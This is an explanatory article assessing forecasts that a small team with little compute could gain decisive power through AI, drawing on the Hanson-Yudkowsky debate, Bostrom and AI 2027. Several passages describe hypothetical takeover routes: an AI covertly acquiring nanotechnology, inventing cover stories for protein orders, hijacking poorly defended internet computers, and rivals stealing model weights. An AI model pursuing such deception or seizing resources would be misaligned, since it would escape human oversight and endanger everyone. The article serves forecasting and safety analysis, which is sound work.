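# Forecasts that a small team with little computing power could gain decisive advantage through AI

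## What does a small-team takeoff forecast claim?

A small-team takeoff forecast is a prediction that a few people with ordinary computers will build an AI that soon outmatches the rest of the world. In the usual version, a handful of programmers work in a basement for some years, find an idea that everyone else has missed, and switch on a program that can improve its own design. Each improvement makes the program better at finding the next. Within weeks it is more capable than every government and company, and whoever controls it, or the program itself if nobody does, can decide what happens to everyone else. Some prominent writers on AI expected something like this between the 1990s and the mid-2010s, and a few researchers still do.

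The scenario is best known as "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky borrowed for a 2011 public debate with the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) includes the transcript and the long exchange of blog posts that the two began in 2008. Yudkowsky pictured a team much like the small AI projects of the time, which would add a deep insight of its own to others' published work and end up with an AI able to reprogram itself. Hanson thought this possible but unlikely.

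### Terms

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, too short for most outsiders to respond. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term more narrowly in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, using "fast" for minutes to days and "moderate" for months or years, according to the chapter summary in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book. Yudkowsky and Hanson call a fast takeoff inside one project "foom".

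Recursive self-improvement means that an AI improves the methods that make it capable, then uses the gain to improve them further. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI stores its memories with some algorithm X, and a programmer asks it to write a better one. The AI treats this like any other task, but once it has finished, it can replace X in its own code and tackle the next task with a better memory.

A decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term, is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world if it chose to.

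Compute is the computing power that goes into AI, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training compute is the total used to produce a model, inference compute is what it takes to run the finished model, and experiment compute is what researchers use to try out ideas before and alongside the final training run. Experiment compute is easy to overlook and can be very large. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went to the final training runs of models it released. The cost of a final run therefore understates what a pioneer has to spend, though it may be closer to the cost for an imitator, who can skip most of the experiments after learning what works.

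Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. A sudden improvement in efficiency can create a hardware overhang, a stock of existing computers that the new method could use at once. If someone could run a human-level AI on one desktop machine, the world would already contain enough desktop machines for many millions of copies. A participant in Grace's reading group doubted that such a reserve would still be there, because if extra hardware is cheap and helps, the project would presumably have used it long before its AI reached human level.

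Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developer to others. It happens through publication, leaks, staff who change jobs, and imitation. In a review of its 2025 findings, Epoch AI judged that whatever the best models can do is likely to be widely available within a year.

### Five claims in one forecast

The basement scenario needs five things to be true:

1. Modest hardware is enough.
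2. Few people and few ideas are enough.
3. Improvement feeds on itself quickly.
4. Rivals do not copy the advance in time.
5. The lead gives its holder power over everyone else.

Any of these can hold while the others fail, and different evidence bears on each.

"Modest" hardware is hardware that a small group could buy or rent without attracting notice, and it must be enough for the experiments as well as the final program. Steven Byrnes gives the most extreme current estimate in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He guesses that an AI with human-level ability and speed would need about one gaming graphics card, both to train from scratch and to run.

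Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about whether a few insights could be enough to build a powerful AI. Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly a matter of architecture, and that architecture is mostly a matter of deep insights, which a few clever people might have. Hanson answered that most tools also depend on thousands of small insights that build up across a large community of makers and users. Byrnes suggests that getting from a barely impressive prototype of the right kind to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. By his reading, *AI 2027*, a scenario built around today's kind of AI, assumes millions of person-years.

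Yudkowsky's side of the debate illustrates the claim about feedback with compound interest. A bondholder who spends the interest might receive $10 a year, or $30 over three years, while one who uses it to buy more bonds earns interest on a growing sum. If y is the holding and m the rate of return, the holding grows according to dy/dt = m·y, so a holding that starts at 1 grows exponentially as y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky did not believe that equations like this could describe a real self-improving AI. He also accepted that self-improvement might fizzle out. For example, a compiler (a program that turns code into machine instructions) can optimise itself once, gain perhaps 50% in speed, and never improve again.

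Whether improvement fizzles or runs away depends on k, the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. Physicists use the same letter for neutrons in a chain reaction. With k = 0.5, one improvement leads to half of another, then a quarter, and the total never passes 2. With k = 1.1, the total grows until something else runs out, but the takeoff need not be fast. The pace doubles about every seven rounds, which takes seven years if a round lasts a year and a week if it lasts a day.

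Grace gives an example of how weak the loop can be in practice. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvement arrives very slightly sooner. Bostrom used the word "crossover" for the point at which a system does most of the work of improving itself, and a firm like this is far from that point.

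Whether rivals can copy a leading team depends on how well it keeps its secrets. In 2008 Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others. The gap is wider when success depends on a few crucial choices, and narrower when information leaks or competitors share technical standards. He thought the pioneers of farming and industry gained much less of an advantage than the first life did, mainly because information had come to leak more easily. A slower takeoff requires keeping the secret for longer. Yudkowsky maintained that a foom lasting two years would still support his argument. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that two years of secrecy is difficult "but is hardly unheard-of".

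A large gain in capability would not obviously give a small team decisive power. In the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), participants considered a rough estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant objected that the team would not need to outproduce the world if it could overpower the world's armies. Christiano thought much depended on whether the jump was rapid and surprised others.

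### Fast is not the same as local

Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about where growth would happen, and less about how fast. If an economy doubled every month, it would be 4,096 times as large after a year, which is a takeoff by any standard. But if every company in it grew at that same rate, one that started with 1% of the economy would still have 1%, and none would have taken over. Hanson's historical example is the Industrial Revolution, which raised the world economy's growth rate many times over. Edinburgh, one of the places where it started, gained some advantage but still needed to trade with everyone else.

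The proposition for the 2011 debate was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger fraction of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had. The comparison was an attempt to make "local" measurable.

A fast, local takeoff could also happen inside one very large company, with thousands of researchers and data centres worth billions of dollars. That would confirm the claim about feedback, and possibly those about copying and power, but refute the claims about hardware and team size. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 7*, where the atomic bomb came up as a parallel, Grace thought it plausible that the United States could have used its early monopoly to dominate the world. She added that the country was already a large fraction of the world, and that any small group inside the project would have found it hard to do the same.

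A local takeoff might not require recursive self-improvement. Byrnes expects a new kind of AI to be so much better from the start that the first team to get it working would pull ahead before the program improved itself at all. In that version, a sudden jump in capability replaces the feedback loop, and the forecast depends more on the other four claims.

### How the claims combine

The basement scenario requires all five claims to be true, so its probability is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given the first two, and so on. The figures below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

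| Claim | Chance that it holds, if those above it hold | Chance that all hold so far |
|---|---|---|
| Modest hardware is enough | 50% | 50% |
| Few people and few ideas are enough | 40% | 20% |
| Improvement feeds on itself quickly | 40% | 8% |
| Rivals do not copy the advance in time | 50% | 4% |
| The lead gives its holder power | 50% | 2% |

No single figure here is dismissive, yet the product is 2%. Someone who gives every step 80% arrives at about 33%.

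The words "if those above it hold" matter because the claims affect one another. Cheap hardware makes the basement project possible, but it also lets anyone who hears of the idea use it. Byrnes expects that once his new kind of AI is known and developed, probably tens of thousands of actors will be able to train a superintelligence. A reader might therefore lower the 50% for copying to 20%, which reduces the total to 0.8%. A fast takeoff is a reason to raise that figure instead. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* sets out, before attacking it, the argument that a takeoff of days would leave existing institutions no time to check the AI. A reader more persuaded by this might raise the 50% to 80%, which brings the total to 3.2%. Anyone who multiplies the five chances as if they were independent will miss these effects.

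Chains like this one tend to make a forecast look too unlikely. A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion noted that people tend to overestimate the difficulty of easy tasks, so a problem looks harder once it is divided into ten parts. Grace laid out Bostrom's case for a fairly quick takeoff as ten steps, several of them assumptions he had not stated. She mostly doubted one of them, that progress before crossover would be explosive or that crossover was close. A critic who assigns 80% to each of ten steps and multiplies them gets 11% without finding a serious fault in any of them. The product also covers only one route, and a group might gain a decisive advantage by another.

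### Judging a forecast whose event has not happened

By October 2026 no small team had gained a decisive advantage through AI, but that alone does little to refute a forecast without a deadline. Byrnes reports that most AI safety researchers regard the old scenario as somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified", while he still expects something close to it. Deciding who is right requires looking at what the forecasters' reasoning implied about the years since they made their forecasts.

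Hanson did something similar for the past in 2008. Yudkowsky had explained the history of life and technology by changes in the process that does the designing. He ranked natural selection and then human minds as the major changes, above a few inventions such as sex, writing and science. Hanson reasoned that if Yudkowsky was right, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with the changes he ranked highest. Hanson checked this against the fossil record and the arrival of farming and industry and found a poor match, though he conceded that the fossil evidence is thin.

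The five claims can be tested the same way, without waiting for a takeoff. If modest hardware is enough, the best systems should not keep needing more compute. If a few ideas are enough, small groups should account for much of the progress. If groups can keep their ideas secret, the leaders should stay ahead.

How much an observation should count depends on how much more likely it was under one view than under the other. Suppose a reader gives the small-team forecast a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. (These numbers are invented too.) She then learns that for a decade the leading AI systems have all come from companies with huge data centres. Suppose this had a 30% chance if the forecast is right and a 90% chance if it is wrong. Her odds fall by a factor of three, to 1 to 12, and her probability falls to about 8%. If she had instead learned only that there has been no runaway AI yet, which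 had a 90% chance if the forecast is right and was certain if it is wrong, her probability would have fallen to about 18%.

That second observation is weak because Yudkowsky expected an initial period without a foom. On his account, a weak AI that tries to rewrite itself achieves nothing, and in the 2008 exchange he allowed "some number of years" in which programmers push the system towards the critical point without help from the self-improvement loop. The record up to 2026 can count heavily against the claims about hardware and team size, which concern those years as much as the takeoff itself. It provides much less evidence about how strong the feedback will be past the critical point, or about what a group could do with a lead that nobody has yet had.

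A defender can also say, as Byrnes does, that the record concerns the wrong kind of AI. Byrnes expects a very different learning algorithm, so he regards the relation between compute and performance in today's systems as irrelevant to it. He may be right, but this forecast is narrower than the original, and its defenders need to argue that the other kind of AI exists and that a small team will find it first.

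## Who made these forecasts, and what did they predict?

The idea behind these forecasts comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that could far outdo any person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is such a task, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky restates Good's thesis as a process that continues until machines vastly exceed human intelligence. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Technological singularity*).

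Good's thesis is about what the machine could do once it exists, not how many people or how much hardware it would take to build it. It fits a government with the world's largest computer as well as it fits a hobbyist. It also leaves open how quickly the machines would improve, since each round of design could take a week or a decade.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity" in 1983 as a name for the transition that would follow the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. In a 1993 essay he wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010) gave the same range. The 1993 essay described several routes to greater-than-human intelligence. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent, a large network might do so together with its users, people might merge closely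 with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge thought most of these routes depended on better hardware, which the whole computer industry was producing at a steady rate. He expected the transition to be very quick, but he did not predict that a small team would cause it.

### The Singularity Institute's plan

Yudkowsky added the idea of a small team to these forecasts. He wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996, when he was 17. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates his first design document, "Coding a Transhuman AI", to 1998. He wanted to build what he called a seed AI, a program that starts out less intelligent than a human and overtakes humans through recursive self-improvement. When someone suggested in 1998 that a team would build a superintelligence, not Yudkowsky alone, he replied, "Don't be too sure of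 that."

Early on, he imagined using a great deal of hardware. *The next 100 months*, a 1999 mailing-list post, lays out a timeline he hoped for. In it, an institute tests its AI in July 2007 on all the spare computing power on the planet, which the world donates to a charity for one day each month.

His first detailed plan did not rely on a small team either. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) argued that a mind is too complex for any single project with a realistic budget, and that building one quickly would take an industry. He proposed releasing a new programming language and a basic AI architecture as open-source software. Companies would use the AI to write and debug programs more cheaply, their profits would attract more programmers, and the improvements would go back into the shared code. A nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, would organise this and eventually turn the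 best version into a seed AI.

Yudkowsky expected the Institute to start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people once it had a major sponsor. His best guess was that it needed about $100,000 to begin, and $300,000 to be sure of surviving for three years. His target date was 2010, or preferably 2005, which he chose as a deadline more than as a prediction. He feared that nanotechnology, the building of machines and materials atom by atom, could lead to a war that killed everyone, and he thought there was an even chance that the technology would arrive by about 2010. He expected AI to take until about 2020 at its existing pace, so he thought someone had to speed it up.

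By the end of the plan, the industry has receded and events move to the Institute's own premises. Once the seed AI shows signs that it can go all the way, it needs enough hardware to run on. Yudkowsky considered three possibilities:

- The computers in the Institute's basement are enough.
- The Institute can quietly rent enough for a few days, for a couple of million dollars.
- No existing computer is enough, and the researchers keep working until a better one appears.

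Yudkowsky expected the AI to pass quickly from well below human intelligence to well above it. The basement housing the AI would also hold a small nanotechnology laboratory, with a special microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. The AI would use this equipment to develop full nanotechnology in a couple of days, or at most a couple of weeks. Microscopic machines would then spread around the world in secret until there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. Yudkowsky hoped for a benevolent outcome, but this much power would fully qualify as a decisive strategic advantage.

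Yudkowsky soon dropped the industry from his main plan. He set up the Institute in July 2000 and explained in a note he added afterwards that a private research team would now design the seed AI in three stages. He thought he understood the problem better and might need fewer resources, but he kept the older strategy as a fallback.

In *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (2001), Yudkowsky also expected to need less hardware. He was answering a correspondent who had watched his expected date move from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. He said he no longer pictured the human race pooling its computers, because he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers linked together. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000, which would bring his earlier figure of 10<sup>17</sup>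 operations a second down to between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>14</sup>. He reasoned that because neurons fire at most a couple of hundred times a second, the brain uses vast numbers of them in parallel to do what a fast chip could do in sequence. He still allowed that the AI might not arrive until 2020.

Another reader, Samantha Atkins, asked where she could find the development plan, funding and staff. Yudkowsky conceded the next day that he had none of them yet. He had said only that he thought he knew how to do it. The Institute would first get tax-exempt status, then work out the design in enough detail for engineers to start, then raise money and hire them. When Atkins asked for evidence and peer review of the argument about neurons, he answered that his job was to make his best guess from the best argument he had.

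Yudkowsky also had reasons other than low cost for wanting a small team. In July 2001 he argued that open-source development works best when programmers already understand what they are building and can work loosely together, whereas an AI would probably need "a very tightly knit team", especially at first. He added that everyone on the team would have to contribute creativity and deep understanding throughout. On this view, a hundred average programmers can't replace ten exceptional ones, so a large company would benefit little from its main advantage, the ability to hire more people.

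In another post from 2001, Yudkowsky all but ruled out a gradual outcome. He wrote that if someone created a seed AI that day, either the world's existing computers would be enough for a hard (abrupt) takeoff, or the AI would run without much effect on society. He expected the physical side of the takeoff to take days, three or four if the AI had to rely on courier deliveries.

The practical goals were much more modest. The first milestones in *Milestones for GISAI* (2001) were to get the AI's parts working separately, and then to get them to produce together a single thought that the programmers had arranged entirely in advance. By 2004 the Singularity Institute had decided that it could not responsibly begin the project until it had a theory of how to make an AI friendly to humans. In its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), the Institute asked for donations to pay Yudkowsky a subsistence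 salary while he worked on that theory, and thanked its first major donor for pledging $2,000. Yudkowsky later wrote on his website that he no longer considered his 2002 theory of AI design useful for building an AI.

Seven years later, the Institute had still not assembled the team. In notes of a conversation with GiveWell (2011), an organisation that evaluates charities, the Institute listed four full-time employees, paid between $36,000 and $80,000, and described its outreach as groundwork for assembling a team later. The missed target of 2010 is evidence against Yudkowsky's dates and his confidence in his design. But it is poor evidence about what a funded group of the planned size could have done, because the Institute never hired one.

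Like Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had a small team in mind when he considered whether rapid progress towards general AI would take something like the Manhattan Project. In *What would it take to move rapidly* (2010), he asked for around ten of the right people working full-time on AI development and around five more programmers. He presented this as the minimum for reasonably fast progress and did not claim that the group would dominate anyone.

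### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson disputed Yudkowsky's argument, and the two debated it for several weeks at the end of 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for.

Hanson began with a thought experiment in which a venture capitalist considers UberTool, a company that has found a set of tools that can help improve one another. The company plans to spend millions on repeated rounds of improvement, keep the main advances to itself, and emerge only when its costs are so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success. He noted that mutual improvement does happen but usually runs out quickly. By his count, at most three episodes of it in human history had been large and long enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate.

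Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would need an innovation in the same class as animal brains, human brains, farming and industry, and he thought farming was too low a standard.

Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, the computer scientist best known for inventing the mouse. In a 1962 paper, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better ones. He led a skilled group for years, and in 1968 he showed about a thousand computer professionals a working system with a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. He understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier than almost anyone, and he planned to compound that advantage. Hanson asked what odds would have been reasonable, at the time, on Engelbart's team taking over the world.

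Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Hanson did not think that a few missing insights had held the team back, and he doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped much. The team's tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving those tools.

Yudkowsky thought the decisive difference was how quickly a competitor's output becomes part of the competitor itself. He suggested that this was why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the idea, and that he could not see why an AI would build on its past wins any better than a human team with good tools.

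Engelbart's case is good evidence against the general claim that a small group with self-improving tools will pull away from everyone else, but it is weaker evidence about AI. Engelbart's programmers had better software after ten years but the same brains, while Yudkowsky's AI would rewrite the part of itself that does the thinking. The group also lost its funding, which makes the test harder to interpret. Hanson's strongest point, that the group had years to show that its tools sped up its own work and failed to do so, holds despite both objections.

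Hanson returned to this in 2010 by comparing minds to cities. New York is worth trillions of dollars more than most land of the same area, mainly because of how it is organised, and nobody fully understands why it works so well. Yet few people worry that someone will discover a deep theory of cities, build a vastly better one and use the profits to conquer the world. Cities work because their builders get many details right, and Hanson thought minds were similar, with so many interdependent parts that they improve best through gradual change.

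The two also disagreed about how to settle such a question. Hanson wanted to test new concepts on familiar cases before applying them to the distant future. Yudkowsky asked how an observer before humans existed, limited to concepts proven by then, could have foreseen human intelligence. Hanson granted that such an observer might not have had enough evidence.

### What Yudkowsky meant by foom

In December 2008 Yudkowsky predicted a "fast, local increase in capability", where fast meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He expected the resulting AI to be far more intelligent than anything else in existence. It could quickly deliver technology that would take humans decades to develop, probably including full nanotechnology. In his scenario the AI now ordered custom proteins over the internet, with delivery in 72 hours, and there was no longer a laboratory in the Institute's basement.

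Hanson found it hard to believe that a week-old AI that had had no visible effect on the outside world beyond ordering a few proteins would know how to turn them into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Yudkowsky pointed out that ribosomes, the parts of living cells that assemble proteins, are already fairly general molecular factories, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could invent cover stories for its orders.

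Yudkowsky listed the ways he thought AI might and might not develop. The list is unusually useful because it includes outcomes that would be evidence against his views.

| Path | Yudkowsky's judgement in 2008 |
|---|---|
| Programmers with only partial understanding build a mind that is less intelligent than they are but much faster. It improves itself to the level of a very smart human, works out how intelligence operates, and races on to superintelligence. | Possible, and the main nightmare scenario |
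| Programmers build a mind that does many tasks well but cannot really modify itself. They push it fairly smoothly up to average human level. It already uses huge amounts of hardware, or gains little from more. | Possible but less likely, and would count against him to some degree |
| Programmers with a deep understanding build a mind that can modify itself with provable precision. | Possible, and the only route he saw to a safe AI |
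| A self-modifying AI climbs from stupidity to the level of a very smart human, then stops. | Should not happen |
| Programmers push a mind up to human level and somewhat beyond. It keeps improving smoothly, without understanding its own workings and without an explosion. | Should not happen |
| Many specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills, and the whole economy accelerates together. | Should not happen |

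The last row is Yudkowsky's summary of what Hanson expected, and Yudkowsky warned that the summary might be wrong. Yudkowsky rejected Hanson's forecast partly because he believed it would be very hard for AIs of different designs to share what they had learned.

None of these paths specifies how many programmers are involved. The path that Yudkowsky admitted would count against him resembles what large companies have done since, with engineers using enormous amounts of hardware to improve their systems. If those systems keep improving smoothly well past human level, they will have followed a path that he ruled out.

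His assumptions about hardware come from other posts in the exchange. He guessed, without real numbers, that a human-level mind could run on an ordinary desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996. But he did not expect the AI to stay on its original hardware. In one example, an AI running on a thousand processors is improving so slowly that its next planned changes will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or finds profitable work and rents a larger cluster. With far more computing power, it could start improving rapidly. The builders in this version need only modest hardware, though the AI may use much more by the time it takes over the world.

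### The brain in the basement

The 2011 debate in which Yudkowsky presented the basement scenario took place in June at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, according to the community site LessWrong's page on the dispute. *Tracing the steps*, a later essay about the debate, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the fastest kind of intelligence explosion is an AI rewriting its own source code.

Yudkowsky cited human evolution as support. Natural selection had worked on brains for hundreds of millions of years before one new design, the human brain, suddenly achieved far more than any other. He had made the argument more carefully in 2008. Human brains are only about three times larger than expected for a primate of human size, and their basic anatomy is not very different from a chimpanzee's, yet only humans build cities and spacecraft. A small team might therefore get an enormous gain from a few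 final changes to a design. Yudkowsky called this only a light suggestion, because the human and chimpanzee lines separated long enough ago for many complicated changes to accumulate.

Hanson answered that a mind's content, meaning everything it knows, matters more than its architecture, meaning its basic design. He had already defended this position in December 2008, citing Cyc, a long-running project in which Douglas Lenat and his colleagues were entering common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat had concluded that AI programs fail mainly because they know too little. Hanson argued that if Lenat was right, a takeoff based on a better architecture becomes less plausible.

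Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no real knowledge, only English words that meant nothing to the program. He would not have feared it even if a million programmers had worked on it with a computer the size of the moon. Hanson replied that nobody yet knew whether answering encyclopedia questions was the best ability to start with.

Whether a small team could gain a decisive advantage depends on whether the bottleneck in building AI is architecture or knowledge. A few people can write a new architecture if they have the right idea, but they cannot write down most of what humanity knows. If knowledge is the bottleneck, they need either many helpers or a machine that learns it for itself. The second option could still work for a small team, but only if the learning takes little computing power.

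In his 2013 report on intelligence explosions, Yudkowsky allowed for a large agency with huge amounts of hardware as well as a small team in a basement.

### Bostrom on the size of the winning project

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that the size of the project needed would depend on the route to superintelligence. He expected some routes to need a large project. Whole brain emulation, for example, means scanning a human brain in fine detail and running a copy of it on a computer, which would take many kinds of expertise and a lot of expensive equipment.

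Bostrom found AI harder to judge. He thought it might take a very large research programme, but that a small group might manage it, and he did not rule out a lone hacker. Even then, the person or group might supply the last critical idea and put everything together after decades of work by scientists around the world. He thought a small group was more likely to succeed if the AI was a simple system based on a few correct principles. A system with many parts to adjust and a large stock of knowledge to load by hand would favour a bigger project. Secrecy would also favour a bigger project, because small groups benefit more when others publish their results or release their code.

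Bostrom's view is more cautious than the Institute's plan and comes close to a compromise between Yudkowsky and Hanson. A small team has a chance if architecture matters most, but probably not if content and fine detail do. Bostrom also distinguished the number of people who build a system from the number who control it, so an enormous project can still leave power with a small group. The Manhattan Project employed well over 100,000 people at its peak, but very few of them had any say over the bomb.

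Bostrom argued that whether the leading project would have close rivals depended mainly on how long the takeoff lasted. If it lasted only days or weeks, a second project was unlikely to be at the same stage, so the leader would probably be alone. If it lasted for years, others would have time to catch up. He also thought that a government that understood the stakes might take over a small project.

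### From the basement to the data centre

After 2015, the leading takeoff scenarios shifted to large companies. The clearest example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues published in April 2025. It centres on OpenBrain, a fictional American company that owns some of the largest data centres in the world. Early in the story, OpenBrain releases a model trained with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, about 50 times the scenario's figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. OpenBrain then builds enough capacity for a training run ten times larger.

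This scenario shares much with the older forecast. OpenBrain uses its models to speed up its own AI research, keeps the best of them for internal use, and reaches superintelligence within a year of automating most of its programming. By then a small number of executives and officials are making decisions that affect everyone. But the scenario replaces the single AI improving itself on a small computer with a project that needs far more computing power. In the spring of 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model that can program better than any human, and a shortage of computing power for experiments still slows its researchers down.

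Rivals also play a much larger part in AI 2027 than in the basement version, where no rival knows there is anything to copy. In AI 2027, other American companies are three to nine months behind OpenBrain. China gathers much of its computing power into one national effort and steals one of OpenBrain's models early in 2027. A lead of a few months matters only because progress has become so fast.

*AI 2027* is therefore a forecast of a fast takeoff without being a forecast about a small team.

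The table compares the main forecasts. "Not stated" means that the argument or scenario leaves the point open.

| Forecaster | Year | Compute assumed | Team size | Speed | Expected spread to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Vinge | 1993 | Steady growth in hardware across the industry | Not stated | Very fast once it begins | Not stated |
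| Yudkowsky, first plan | 2000 | Computers in the basement, or a supercomputer rented for days | Up to a couple of dozen at the Institute, with a whole industry behind them | A sharp jump near human level, then nanotechnology in days or weeks | Early tools open to all; final stage in secret |
| Yudkowsky, revised plan | 2001 | A cluster of ordinary computers | A closed, tightly knit team; number not stated | Days | Not stated |
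| Yudkowsky, in debate with Hanson | 2008–2011 | Perhaps one desktop to run a human-level mind; more from the internet or by renting | A small project | Weeks or hours | Very little before the takeoff is over |
| Hanson | 2008–2011 | Not stated | Large numbers of firms and workers | Possibly much faster growth, shared across the economy | Wide, through trade, leaks and common standards |
| Bostrom | 2014 | Depends on the route | Anything from a lone hacker to a very large project | Fast or moderate more likely than slow | Less, the faster the takeoff |
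| Kokotajlo and colleagues | 2025 | Training runs of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and more | A large company, plus hundreds of thousands of AI copies | Less than a year from automated programming to superintelligence | American rivals 3–9 months behind; China steals a model |

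## How much computing power has leading AI needed?

Leading AI systems have needed far more computing power than a basement project would have had. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about a billion times as much computation to train as the image-recognition program that set off the current wave of AI in 2012. But most of the early forecasts were estimates of how fast a computer must be, in FLOP per second, to run a human-level mind. They included little about the total computation needed to produce one.

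### How fast a computer would a mind need?

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec made an early estimate of the human brain's computing power. He scaled up from the retina, whose computations scientists understood better than those of the rest of the brain. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay Yudkowsky wrote as imaginary arguments with other forecasters, puts Moravec's result at 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and human-level AI to arrive with them. In 2008 an American supercomputer called Roadrunner passed 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure, but nobody knew how to build human-level AI with it.

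Yudkowsky thought that Moravec's figure was too high. In his 2008 exchange with Hanson, he roughly guessed that a desktop computer from that year, or perhaps from 1996, would be enough. He thought that evolution had not designed the brain very cleverly, and he still relied on his 2001 argument about slow neurons. The brain can fit only about a hundred consecutive steps into a task such as recognising a face. He suspected that most of its parallel activity compensated for this by looking up stored answers that a faster machine could work out.

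Comparing his guess with the others requires the speed of those desktops. A typical 1996 machine had a processor running at up to 200 million ticks a second and performed about 10<sup>8</sup> FLOP per second in practice. A good 2008 desktop had four processor cores, each doing about four operations per tick at three billion ticks a second, or roughly 5 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP per second in total.

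Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made a much more careful estimate in 2020. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) sets out the inputs to one of his methods. The brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses (connections between neurons), and each passes on a signal every one to ten seconds. That gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals a second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, so the total is 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second.

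| Estimate | Speed needed to run a human-level mind (operations per second) | Equivalent in 2008 desktops |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10<sup>13</sup> | 200 |
| The inventor Ray Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 400,000 |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | 5 × 10<sup>10</sup> or less | 1 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> | 200 to 2 million |
| Median forecast on the website Metaculus, early 2023 | 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 6 million |

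Yudkowsky's figure is 200 times lower than the lowest of the others. He defends the gap by pointing out that fast serial hardware can imitate slow parallel hardware, as when a chip that does a thousand operations in a row stands in for a thousand neurons that each do one. The reverse is often impossible, because extra neurons can't speed up a calculation in which every step depends on the last. Precise hardware can also imitate noisy hardware more easily than the other way round. These are good reasons to think that some program could match the brain with fewer operations than the brain uses, but they don't show that it could do so with hundreds of times fewer, or that anyone is close to writing it.

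In later remarks quoted in *Thoughts on hardware*, Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind on a 286, a chip from 1982. He thought human researchers might eventually get one running on a home computer from 1995, but he didn't know whether that would take them more like a hundred years or a thousand. If it takes that long, a small team could not plan on running a human-level mind on a 1996 desktop, though civilisation might approach that level of efficiency in the distant future.

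The 286 claim has also met specific objections. A modest video feed, at 640 by 480 pixels and 30 frames a second, delivers about nine million pixels a second. A 286 ran at around ten million clock ticks a second and needed several ticks for most instructions, so it couldn't read every pixel even once. It could also address only 16 megabytes of memory, and *Thoughts on hardware* doubts that this is enough to hold what a person knows about the world.

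### How much would it take to train one?

A brain also has to learn. If it runs at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, in the middle of Carlsmith's range, it performs about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in thirty years, or about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds. A 2008 desktop would need over 600,000 years to do this. So even if a machine could learn as efficiently as a person, Yudkowsky's desktop would be far too slow to train a mind from scratch, unless his programmers found a shorter way or wrote most of the mind themselves. He planned for his seed AI to start from a design that people had worked out, with little training.

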